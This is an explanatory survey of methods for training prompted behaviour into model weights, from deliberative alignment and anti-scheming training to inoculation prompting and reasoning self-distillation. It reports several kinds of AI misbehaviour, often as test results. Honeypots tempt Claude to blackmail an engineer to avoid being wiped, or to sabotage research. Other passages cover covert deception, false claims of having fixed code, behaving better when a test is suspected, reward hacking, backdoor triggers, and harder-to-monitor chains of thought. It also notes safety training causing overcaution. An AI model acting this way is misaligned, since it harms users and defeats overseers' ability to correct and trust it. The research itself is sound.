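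The procedure also made the model overcautious. Applying it to ordinary requests made the model refuse more harmless ones, and even on adversarial requests it could turn a good, specific answer into vague expressions of concern. The team therefore used only adversarial requests, and kept a new response only if the reward model scored it above the model's original answer. This filter is sensible, but the same reward model chose the examples and measured the improvement, so some of the measured improvement comes from the selection itself. Meta also ran all the evaluations in its report with a safety prompt in the context, according to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), so the published scores don't measure how safe the model is without the prompt.

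### Recalling the rules while reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a kind of working, before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used this working to train its safety policies into o1 and related models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related request, put the relevant policy text in the system prompt and sample a chain of thought and an answer. A reward model that can see the policy filters the results.
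3. Delete the policy from the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the chain of thought and the answer.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score answers.

The chains of thought still refer to the policy after step 3 removes it from the input. To reproduce them, the student must learn both what the policy says and how to apply it. Askell and colleagues' student had no chains of thought to copy and learned only to respond as the prompted model would. OpenAI also contrasts its method with earlier ones in which developers used the policy only to label or rank responses, so the model had to infer the rules from examples.

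In one published chain of thought, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. The message asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site. The model decodes it, goes through the policy on helping people break the law, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses. The policy is no longer in the prompt, but the model uses tokens to recall and discuss it.

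OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 models had the best combination of resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, and answering harmless questions that look dangerous. One such question, from OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. GPT-4o and o1 both scored close to perfect on OpenAI's standard refusal test, so harder tests are needed to tell them apart. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the policy text, because o1 reasons before answering and GPT-4o does not.

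The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the method suits a well-meaning model that makes mistakes about written rules, but would only make a model with bad aims better at pursuing them. The method discourages deception only as far as the written rules forbid it, and a model that judges its own training outputs can reinforce its own errors. Mowshowitz also notes that the jailbreaks in the tests were designed for models that don't reason about policy.

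OpenAI later worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, to train versions of o3 and o4-mini on a short "anti-scheming" specification. The specification bans covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. It also requires the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert a human when it can't comply. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, across 26 evaluations, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The evaluations used more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training environments.

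The improvement was smaller on conversations that resemble ordinary use, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. Training reduced such deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, but OpenAI measured it differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable.

One possible reason for the gap is that the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's chain of thought, covert actions became more common, and when they added such remarks, covert actions became rarer. Some of the roughly thirtyfold drop in covert actions may therefore come from models behaving better when they suspect a test. A few serious failures also remained.

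### Training on the reasons for good behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what makes this kind of training generalise. The researchers tested Claude on honeypots, which are fictional situations that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. In one, Claude is running as an agent inside an organisation and reads emails showing that a man named Kyle is about to wipe Claude and is having an affair. Claude can use the affair to blackmail him. The other two honeypots offer chances to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over the three.

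Anthropic trained that model on safety data that consisted almost entirely of chats in which Claude had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the agent scenarios as dramatic stories and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and its text includes plenty of science fiction. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

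The researchers first tried training on situations like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots, sampled responses, and kept about 10,000 in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on these only lowered the rate from 22% to 15%.

They then resampled the responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, and deleted the instruction before training. The best instruction they tried told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and oppose deception. It also told the model to argue against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

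Both sets of responses came from the same honeypots, and the researchers filtered both to remove misbehaviour, but the explanations in them differed. In a published response sampled without the instruction, the model weighs its goals and its rival's dangerous record, then briefly rules out sabotage. In one sampled with the instruction, it works through its duty not to falsify records, acknowledges that the rule it faces is unfair and looks for a legitimate way to object. The models had extended thinking turned off, so these explanations are in the visible responses. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

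| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour on honeypots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Honeypots, no added instruction | 30 | 15 |
| Honeypots, best added instruction | 30 | about 3 |
| Honeypots with added instruction, larger set | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

### The advice dataset

The last row of the table comes from a dataset in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas and faces no temptation itself. The user usually has a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let software take stronger defensive action without human approval. The current limit was set after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new limit and asks what went wrong in that incident. It suggests letting software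 act alone only when the action is small and reversible.

The pipeline uses the constitution, Anthropic's published document on how Claude should behave and why:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it.
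5. Sample a response with an added system instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

This 3-million-token dataset worked as well as the 85-million-token set of honeypots, making it about 28 times as efficient. When Kutasov and colleagues left out step 4, the honeypot rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline. When they left out step 6 instead, it was 19%, barely better than no training.

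The instruction in step 5 was therefore not enough, although an added instruction had worked well on honeypots, where the training situations resembled the test. In the advice dataset, most of the benefit came from step 6, which rewrites each response with the constitution in view. But leaving out step 6 removes both the constitution and the second draft, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. A rewrite without the constitution would be a control equivalent to the dummy prompt described earlier.

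The benefits of training on advice also spread further than those of training on honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues ran the trained models through an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on honeypots improved the honeypot results but did not reduce misbehaviour in the assessment. This leaves the developer worse off, because they lose a test that could have revealed the underlying problem.

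Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell to near zero. In situations very different from the honeypots, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. This comparison is less reliable because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Documents about the constitution

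If reasons help, a developer can try to teach them directly. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out Anthropic's general preference for judgement over strict rules and try to explain the rules they do want Claude to follow. They worry that narrow training can change a model's whole idea of itself. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

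Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss the constitution or fit a world in which it exists. They also generated stories about AIs that behave admirably. They trained a base model (one fresh from pretraining) on this material, then gave it a little ordinary chat training so that it would answer as an assistant. A varied collection of more than 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A well-constructed mixture that emphasized positive stories lowered it from 65% to 19%. These figures can't be compared directly with the advice results, because the models started from a much higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4's 22% and the figures cover only the blackmail test.

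This is compatible with Askell and colleagues' counting example, in which training on a text didn't make a model behave as if that text were in its context, because the new documents describe Claude's character and how it acts, and chat training then teaches the model to speak as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues expected the model to fill in the rest of the character from what it had read. Models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test, so they had learned more than the wording. When the team rewrote the same documents as questions and answers, the models remembered the facts less well.

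The models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, so they did not fully identify with the character. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

To test whether later training would undo the benefit, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model. The versions trained on constitution documents kept their advantage throughout, both in tests about the constitution and in a separate check, a light version of the automated audit. The reinforcement learning used only environments that target harmless behaviour, which the researchers chose because these were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. A long run on coding or mathematics would be a harder test.

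Results from OpenAI suggest that later training does matter. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained models on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs between pretraining and the final stages of training. Documents about misaligned AIs worsened behaviour in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on either kind of document scored about the same. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, and Anthropic's documents described one specific character in detail. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

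Kutasov and colleagues also found that more varied training environments helped. They added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to existing chat environments for harmlessness training, while leaving the user's request unchanged. Scores on the honeypots improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the request. The gain was small, and it was in addition to the gains from the documents and the higher-quality responses.

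### Keeping a trait out of the weights

A prompt can also reduce how much of a behaviour a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) take examples that contain an unwanted trait, add a system prompt that asks for the trait, and fine-tune the model on them. Unlike context distillation, this method keeps the prompt in the training input and removes it only at inference.

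The training data in the simplest experiment consists of mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches GPT-4.1 both habits. When the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" precedes every training example, the model later answers in English but still often writes in capitals. If the prompt instead asks for capitals, the model learns to answer in Spanish and almost never capitalises.

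Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. As with forward KL, supervised fine-tuning pushes the correct token up by the gap between its current probability and 1. If a model starts an answer with a Spanish word 1% of the time without the prompt and 95% of the time with it, the push towards Spanish is 0.99 without the prompt and 0.05 with it. The push towards capitals stays large either way, because the prompt doesn't mention them.

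Two further experiments support this account. In one, a prompt worded much like a successful one, but with no mention of the trait, had no effect. In the other, the team trained a model to write in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

A more serious use is preventing emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in general. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three datasets that cause this problem, one of which contains only odd but harmless tastes in art and music. This nearly eliminated the general misbehaviour, but the models still learned the narrow habits.

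Inoculation has also reduced the effect of backdoors, where an attacker adds training data that makes a model misbehave whenever a secret trigger appears. The system prompt didn't need to name the trigger. Describing an evil assistant that acts on an unusual token and is otherwise harmless was enough. Prompts that didn't mention any kind of trigger worked much less well.

Inoculated behaviour can still come back. Models inoculated against general misbehaviour showed it again under a system prompt such as "You write insecure code", even though that prompt was not used in training and asks only for bad code. Side effects also vary between models. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn to write in capital letters less reliably, but this did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

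Anthropic's "ruthless" instruction ("You stop at nothing to achieve your goals") makes misbehaviour more common when used on its own. Kutasov and colleagues report that placing it before highly aligned responses during training lowered the misbehaviour rate further than training on those responses without it. The method resembles inoculation but has a different purpose, and its training examples contradict the prompt, whereas in inoculation they show what the prompt asks for.

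The same arithmetic may explain why this helps. If a model resists a temptation 80% of the time by default but 30% of the time after the ruthless instruction, an example of good behaviour produces a push of 0.7 instead of 0.2. The training may also teach the model to keep its values when a system prompt encourages it to drop them. Kutasov and colleagues don't test either explanation.

### How far the training reaches

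Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models and can't say how the methods will scale, although the company has used them in every released model since Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the honeypots, but these cover only a handful of situations. If training environments encourage reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its scoring, the researchers don't expect their methods to prevent it. They also can't fully explain why documents work better than chats, which makes the effect in a new setting hard to predict.

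But seven months later, a colleague, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has investigated cases in which Claude attacked real people's computer systems, and Lindsey also mentions AI systems trying to cover up forbidden actions.

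The two accounts are compatible. Advice given in a chat did improve Claude's behaviour as an agent with tools, even though the two settings differ substantially, but Kutasov and colleagues measured the result only on three invented scenarios and an automated audit. A model that does well on these may still fail in long, real tasks. The constitution is also much broader than any of these tests, so a model could follow it on blackmail and still ignore it elsewhere.

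Lindsey raises another problem for deliberative alignment. OpenAI's evidence that its models apply the rules depends on reading their chains of thought. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If a model can decide what to do before it writes anything down, a chain of thought that quotes the right rule is weaker evidence that the rule determined the answer.

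## Step-by-step reasoning trained into shorter answers

A prompt such as "think step by step" makes a model write out its working before it answers, which usually raises accuracy on multi-step problems. Training can teach the model to write out its working without the prompt, or to give the answer without writing out any working. For 12 × 34, the first kind of training produces "48 + 360 = 408" and the second produces only "408".

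Training a model to reason unprompted saves only the few tokens of the prompt. Reasoning models such as o1 reason unprompted, and the plan-then-solve training in the next section has the same aim. Training a model to answer directly, without writing out its reasoning, can save thousands of tokens, but the model must then reach the answer with far less computation. Snell and colleagues had early success with this on eight-digit addition, as described earlier.

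### Distilling System 2 into System 1

The main study of direct answering is *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published before reasoning models were common. Its terms come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow and deliberate. Yu, Xu and colleagues counted any method that generates intermediate text as System 2. They ran Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat with such a method on unlabelled questions, threw away the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the same model to give the final answer straight after the question.

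Without labels, the team couldn't check which answers were right, so it kept the ones the model gave consistently. For questions with one short answer, it ran the method several times, took the majority answer, and dropped the question if there was no majority. For comparisons of two chatbot responses, it ran the method with the responses in both orders and kept the example only if the same response won both times.

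The team tried four methods:

- Rephrase and Respond: the model restates the question in more detail, then answers the restated version. One task was to join the last letters of some words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The other was to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone.
- System 2 Attention: the model rewrites the prompt to remove biased or irrelevant text, then answers. The task was trivia questions, most of which came with biasing text.
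- Branch-Solve-Merge: the model splits an evaluation into parts. To judge two responses, it lists criteria, scores the responses on each one separately and averages the scores.
- Chain of thought: the model writes out its working. The task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for judging, where it gives agreement with human experts. The direct score on GSM8K comes from a prompt with eight solved examples that show no working.

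| Task | Direct answer | With the method | Distilled | Tokens with the method | Tokens after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters (rephrasing) | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 42 | 26 |
| Coin flips (rephrasing) | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 112 | 50 |
| Trivia with biasing text (removing the bias) | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 147 | 56 |
| Judging responses (splitting the evaluation) | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 2,118 | 4 |
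| GSM8K (chain of thought) | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | 270 | 18 |

Practice on the task and majority voting account for more than half of the gain on last letters, where accuracy rose from 30% to 98%. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, without rephrasing but filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%. With rephrasing but no filter, it reached 87.5%. On coin flips, training on direct answers didn't help, so the gain came from rephrasing. Part of the difficulty there was the wording of the question, since adding reminders such as "Flip means reverse" to the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy to 66.8%.

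The filter also contributed to the judging result. AI judges often favour whichever response comes first (or second), and the filter removed every example that showed this bias. The untrained model changed its verdict in 56.7% of cases when the order of the responses changed. Branch-Solve-Merge reduced this to 30.4%, and the distilled model to 12.2%. The improvement carried over to a different set of conversations, where the distilled judge agreed with human experts 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for Branch-Solve-Merge and 68.1% for GPT-4 answering directly.

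The method failed for chain of thought on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The team sampled ten solutions to each training problem, kept the majority answers, and trained on the resulting 7,461 question-answer pairs, but the model did no better than before. In the tasks where the method worked, the intermediate text mainly changes how the model reads the question or what it considers, whereas in GSM8K each line of working uses the result of the line before.

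### What written steps add

The usual explanation for this failure is that a model can do only a fixed amount of serial computation per token. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed at the current position and at earlier ones. An 80-layer model can therefore run at most 80 layer computations in sequence before it produces the first token of its answer. A longer question adds only parallel computation, but writing out intermediate steps lengthens the sequence because each new token is fed back into the first layer. After 100 tokens of working, the sequence can be about 8,000 layer computations long.

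According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results show that transformers that write no intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve these problems, using gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. With unlimited written steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program.

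Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer's power grows with the number of reasoning steps, according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think P is much larger than TC⁰.

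These theorems describe what happens as problems get longer without limit. They do not show that a particular large model can't solve a particular short problem directly, and GSM8K problems are short. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) used a version in which the median test solution has only 24 tokens of working.

Deng and colleagues' results also suggest that limited serial computation isn't the only cause of the 7.1% score. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million weights, on questions and answers without worked steps, and it scored 13%. GPT-4, prompted to answer directly, scored 44%. They had about 378,000 training examples, 50 times as many as Yu and colleagues, whose training answers were only 56.8% correct. These differences in training data probably explain a good part of the failure. The 2024 figure is also a poor guide to current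 models, since Anthropic reports that Claude has recently improved at solving problems without written reasoning.

### Long multiplication without the steps

Deng and colleagues also found a better way to remove the working, which they call stepwise internalization. They delete the steps gradually instead of all at once. They first train a model to write the steps in full, then delete eight more tokens from the start of the working in each epoch (pass through the training data) until only the question and answer remain. Each stage is a small context distillation. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write "48 + 360" before 408, then shorter and shorter endings of that sum, and finally just 408.

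The method works well on multiplication. GPT-2 Small trained only on answers got 29% of four-digit by four-digit products right and 1% of five-digit ones. When the steps were gradually removed during training, it got 100% and 95%. It reached 99% on nine-digit products, where writing out the steps takes 246 tokens, and ran 11 times as fast as a model that writes them out.

The training is fragile. Deleting 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 made it fail on seven-digit products. On nine-digit products, two runs differed only in their random seed, yet one succeeded and the other failed. Deleting from the end of the working did much worse than deleting from the start, probably because the last steps depend on all the earlier ones and leave the model few positions for the hidden work. On eleven-digit products, GPT-2 Small failed when all the steps were removed, but with some left in, it still scored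 over 70% at four times the normal speed.

On GSM8K the method narrowed the gap without closing it. The table gives accuracy in percent for fine-tuned models.

| Model | Writes the steps | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 17 | 35 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 28 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 |

Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens of working because long multiplication is less serial than it looks on paper. The products of single digits don't depend on one another, so a model can compute them all at once, and only the adding and carrying link them. Multiplication is also in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't rule out a direct answer.

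That leaves the question of why ordinary training fails. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied it in a transformer with just two layers. Number the digits of the factors a and b from the right, starting at 0. Digit k of the product, written c_k, then follows from

ĉ_k = (sum of a_i · b_j over all i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

where c_k is the last digit of ĉ_k and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, ĉ_0 is 2 × 4 = 8. Next, ĉ_1 is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1. Finally, ĉ_2 is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. The middle digits of a long product are the hardest, because they combine many pairs of digits from all over the input.

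The two-layer model reached 100% accuracy at multiplying two four-digit numbers when the researchers gradually removed the intermediate steps, but less than 1% when they trained it on answers alone. The answer-only model got about 81% of individual digits right. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then one more, but never learned the four in between. A 12-layer model failed to learn the same digits, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of depth.

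In the first layer of the successful model, each attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier positions) picks out one pair of digits and stores their product. The second layer then collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues produced a similar arrangement without written steps by adding a second training target that required two of the heads to predict ĉ_k. Accuracy rose from under 1% to 99%.

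So the two-layer network could always represent the solution, but training on answers alone didn't find it. The written steps helped during training by showing the model which intermediate values to compute, and afterwards the model could solve the problem without them. This weakens the serial-computation argument as an explanation for failures on problems of ordinary size, though the limit still applies to problems whose steps must happen one after another.

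*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that dependencies between distant digits arise only because researchers write the numbers in a single line. When the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. On this view, written steps are only a partial fix because they keep the one-dimensional layout. But the grid approach requires a different architecture, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to train an existing language model.

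### Teachers that have seen the solution

By 2026 most of this research concerned models that reason at length, often for more than 10,000 tokens. A popular way to train them is on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that is shown the worked solution. The student still writes out its reasoning, but developers hope the reasoning will be better and shorter.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that this can make a model worse at mathematics. They first looked at how seeing the solution changes what the teacher writes. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time, and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

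| Text in the model's context | Score (%) | Response length (tokens) | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution, with the reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A teacher model that has the solution rarely needs to stop and check its work, so it gives "wait" a low probability. Matching the teacher can make a student model less accurate, because the student doesn't have the solution and still needs to check. Suppose the student's first approach is right 60% of the time, and checking fixes half of the failures, which raises its accuracy to 80%. If training stops it from checking, its accuracy falls back to 60%.

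Kim and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the DeepSeek model on 800 of its own correct responses. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition exam, fell only from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the responses without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with the full solution in its context. The training answers were correct in both cases, but the reasoning that led to them differed.

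On-policy training also did damage. With a teacher that saw full solutions, it lowered the same model's AIME score by about 40%, while reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the score slightly. The drop was smaller when the teacher's solution left out the reasoning. It was larger when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, because each round of training also made the teacher more confident. Ye and colleagues also found that a teacher whose weights changed during training did worse than a frozen one.

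Kim and colleagues tested whether the doubt words themselves matter by penalising them during ordinary reinforcement learning. Responses got shorter and scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that doubt is useful, but penalising any ten words might shorten and harm the reasoning. To rule that out, they would need a control that penalises ten unrelated words.

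The same kind of training improves results in some other fields. Earlier researchers had found that accuracy on a chemistry dataset rose as responses got shorter and words expressing doubt became rarer. Kim and colleagues point out that the dataset contains only six kinds of problem, which appear in both the training and test questions. When they trained Qwen3-8B on up to 128 mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on those problems with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, self-distillation scored lower than reinforcement learning. On exams outside the training set, the student models trained on the fewest problems did worst, because expressing doubt is useful mainly on types of problem a model hasn't trained on.

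### The effect of the reasoning budget

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found the same damage in five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families. Average accuracy on three 30-problem competition exams, with 16 attempts per problem, fell by between 0.8 points for OLMo-7B-Think and 6.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. The smallest drop could easily be noise, but accuracy fell in every repeat with a new random seed.

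The result depends on how many tokens the model may use. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models matched or beat the originals, because shorter reasoning is more likely to finish within the limit. At 32,000 tokens or more, they only matched the originals or fell behind. A developer who tests only with a short limit would therefore see an improvement without finding the loss at higher limits.

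The researchers cut training responses off at 4,096 tokens, which might by itself teach a model to be brief. To check this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B under the same limit with different teachers.

| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, problem only | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the solution | 30.8 |

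The length limit can't be the whole cause, because the larger teacher helped when it saw only the problem and did harm when it also saw the solution. The damage also disappeared when Qwen3-4B was trained with thinking mode off and tested with it on. Accuracy was then 59.0%, compared with the original 59.1% and with 53.2% when thinking was on throughout.

Kaur and colleagues trace the harm to "forks", the points in a response where several continuations are plausible and lead to different lines of reasoning. They count a position as a fork if the teacher gives every token a probability below 25%. For a reasoning model, putting the full solution in the teacher's context cut the median share of positions that were forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. For a model without a thinking mode, it made almost no difference, which may be why this training hurts such models less.

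They also scored the same student responses with both kinds of teacher. In one response that went on to reach the right answer, the student changed course with the word "but". The teacher with the solution assigned that word a probability over 300,000 times lower than the student did (the natural log of the ratio was −12.7). Training with this teacher therefore pushes the student away from a change of course that had worked.

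The trained students used words of doubt and checking slightly less often. Backtracking words such as "wait" fell from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, and verification words such as "check" from 1.63 to 1.35. The total number of such words fell mostly because responses were shorter, and a 2% drop in the rate of backtracking can hardly explain much lower accuracy. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that fewer forks cause the drop in accuracy.

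### Instructions in place of answers

Both teams found that the harm shrinks when the teacher sees less of the solution. Kaur and colleagues reduced it by showing the teacher only the final answer. They also mention that one popular self-distillation method now leaves out the teacher's feedback on words that express deliberation, to keep training stable.

Kim and colleagues measure what the context gives away as

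I(answer; context | problem) = H(answer | problem) − H(answer | problem, context)

where H is entropy. If four answers seem equally likely, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. A full solution reduces it to zero and so gives away all 1.39. A general instruction gives away almost nothing, so the teacher still has to find the answer for itself.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, propose using such instructions as the privileged context. Their task is to translate English statements into formal logic, which a solver program then uses to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. They wrote a one-sentence instruction against each type of mistake that a small Qwen model commonly made. One requires a "for all" symbol in every general rule, and another requires a single name for each concept. They compared giving the teacher these instructions with giving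 it the correct formulas for each problem.

The two approaches did about equally well on the training dataset. On other datasets, the correct formulas often hurt performance, while the instructions usually didn't. The team had picked the instructions using Qwen models, so the clearest test was on a different family, OLMo, with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. The figures are percentage-point changes in the chance of solving a problem in all four attempts, compared with a teacher given no extra context.

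| Trained on | Tested on | Correct formulas | One instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA | ProofWriter | −8.7 | +7.9 |
| ProverQA | ProntoQA | −12.5 | −1.3 |
| ProofWriter | ProverQA | −10.0 | +6.4 |
| ProofWriter | ProntoQA | −1.0 | +5.9 |

It is less clear whether the students learned to do what the instructions asked. After training with the instruction to use one name per concept, the Qwen student was more accurate but made slightly more naming errors than before. The "for all" instruction did work as intended. It reduced the share of responses with a missing symbol by 21.9 percentage points, compared with 12.4 points with no instruction.

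ProofWriter contains no "either A or B, but not both" statements, so an instruction for translating them should be useless there and in effect serves as a dummy prompt. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, this instruction raised the score by 1.2 points, while the "for all" instruction raised it by 17.1. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the gains were 2.0 and 3.0 points, so the content of the instruction made little difference.

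In all these experiments the teacher was larger than the student, and translating a few sentences into logic is very different from a long search for a proof. CRISP (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the cases where solutions did damage, because a model acts as its own teacher on mathematics. The teacher's only privileged context is an instruction to be concise. Kim and colleagues, who cite the method as OPSDC, report that it cut the number of tokens on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 57–59%.

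The "be concise" instruction reveals nothing about the answer, which removes one source of harm. But it shortens the reasoning, and the teacher model may leave out useful checks as well as unnecessary text. Harm to reasoning can also be less visible on MATH-500 than on harder tests. The DeepSeek model that Kim and colleagues trained on solution-guided responses lost 29% of its score on MATH-500, compared with 63% on the 2024 AIME. A developer who trains in a "be concise" prompt should therefore test the model on harder problems than those used in training, with a large token limit.

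## Planning and checking workflows

A workflow is a program that calls the model several times, passes text from one call to the next, and may look things up in between. It can prepare different help for the teacher on each problem, whereas an instruction such as "be concise" gives the same help every time. In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) used a method they call On-Policy Harness Self-Distillation to train the effects of two workflows into a model's weights. One workflow drafts an answer and then checks it, and the other plans a solution and then carries it out.

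### A program in place of a prompt

Training follows the on-policy recipe described earlier, in which the student answers a task without help and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token. Here, the frozen copy first reads the text that the workflow's last call would receive. To produce this text, a program runs the workflow on each task x, using the student's current weights for every call. The workflow may draw on material that the student never sees, such as labelled past cases or a worked solution.

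If C(x) is that text and y is the student's answer, the loss at position t is

KL(P_frozen(· | C(x), y before t) ‖ P_student(· | x, y before t))

Zhao and colleagues call this reverse KL, but a formula with the teacher first is normally called forward KL, so it is unclear which one they used.

The student writes the drafts and plans in C(x), so they can improve during training. The frozen copy avoids the instability that Ye and colleagues saw with a moving teacher.

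The loss covers only the last call, not the calls that wrote the draft or the plan, so the student learns to answer like a model that already has a draft or a plan. This is less than learning the whole procedure, although Zhao and colleagues describe the result that way.

### Draft and verify

The first workflow classifies text. In one task, the model reads a description of a Chinese criminal case and names the charges, out of 215 possible ones. In the other, it sorts chemical reactions into ten types. The program keeps a bank of past cases with their correct labels and works as follows:

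1. Find the five past cases most similar to the new one.
2. Show them to the model and ask for a draft label.
3. Search the bank again for five similar cases that have the draft label and five that have other labels.
4. Show the model the new case, the draft and both groups, and ask for a final label.

The teacher's context is the material from step 4. While the bank holds fewer than ten cases, the model answers directly.

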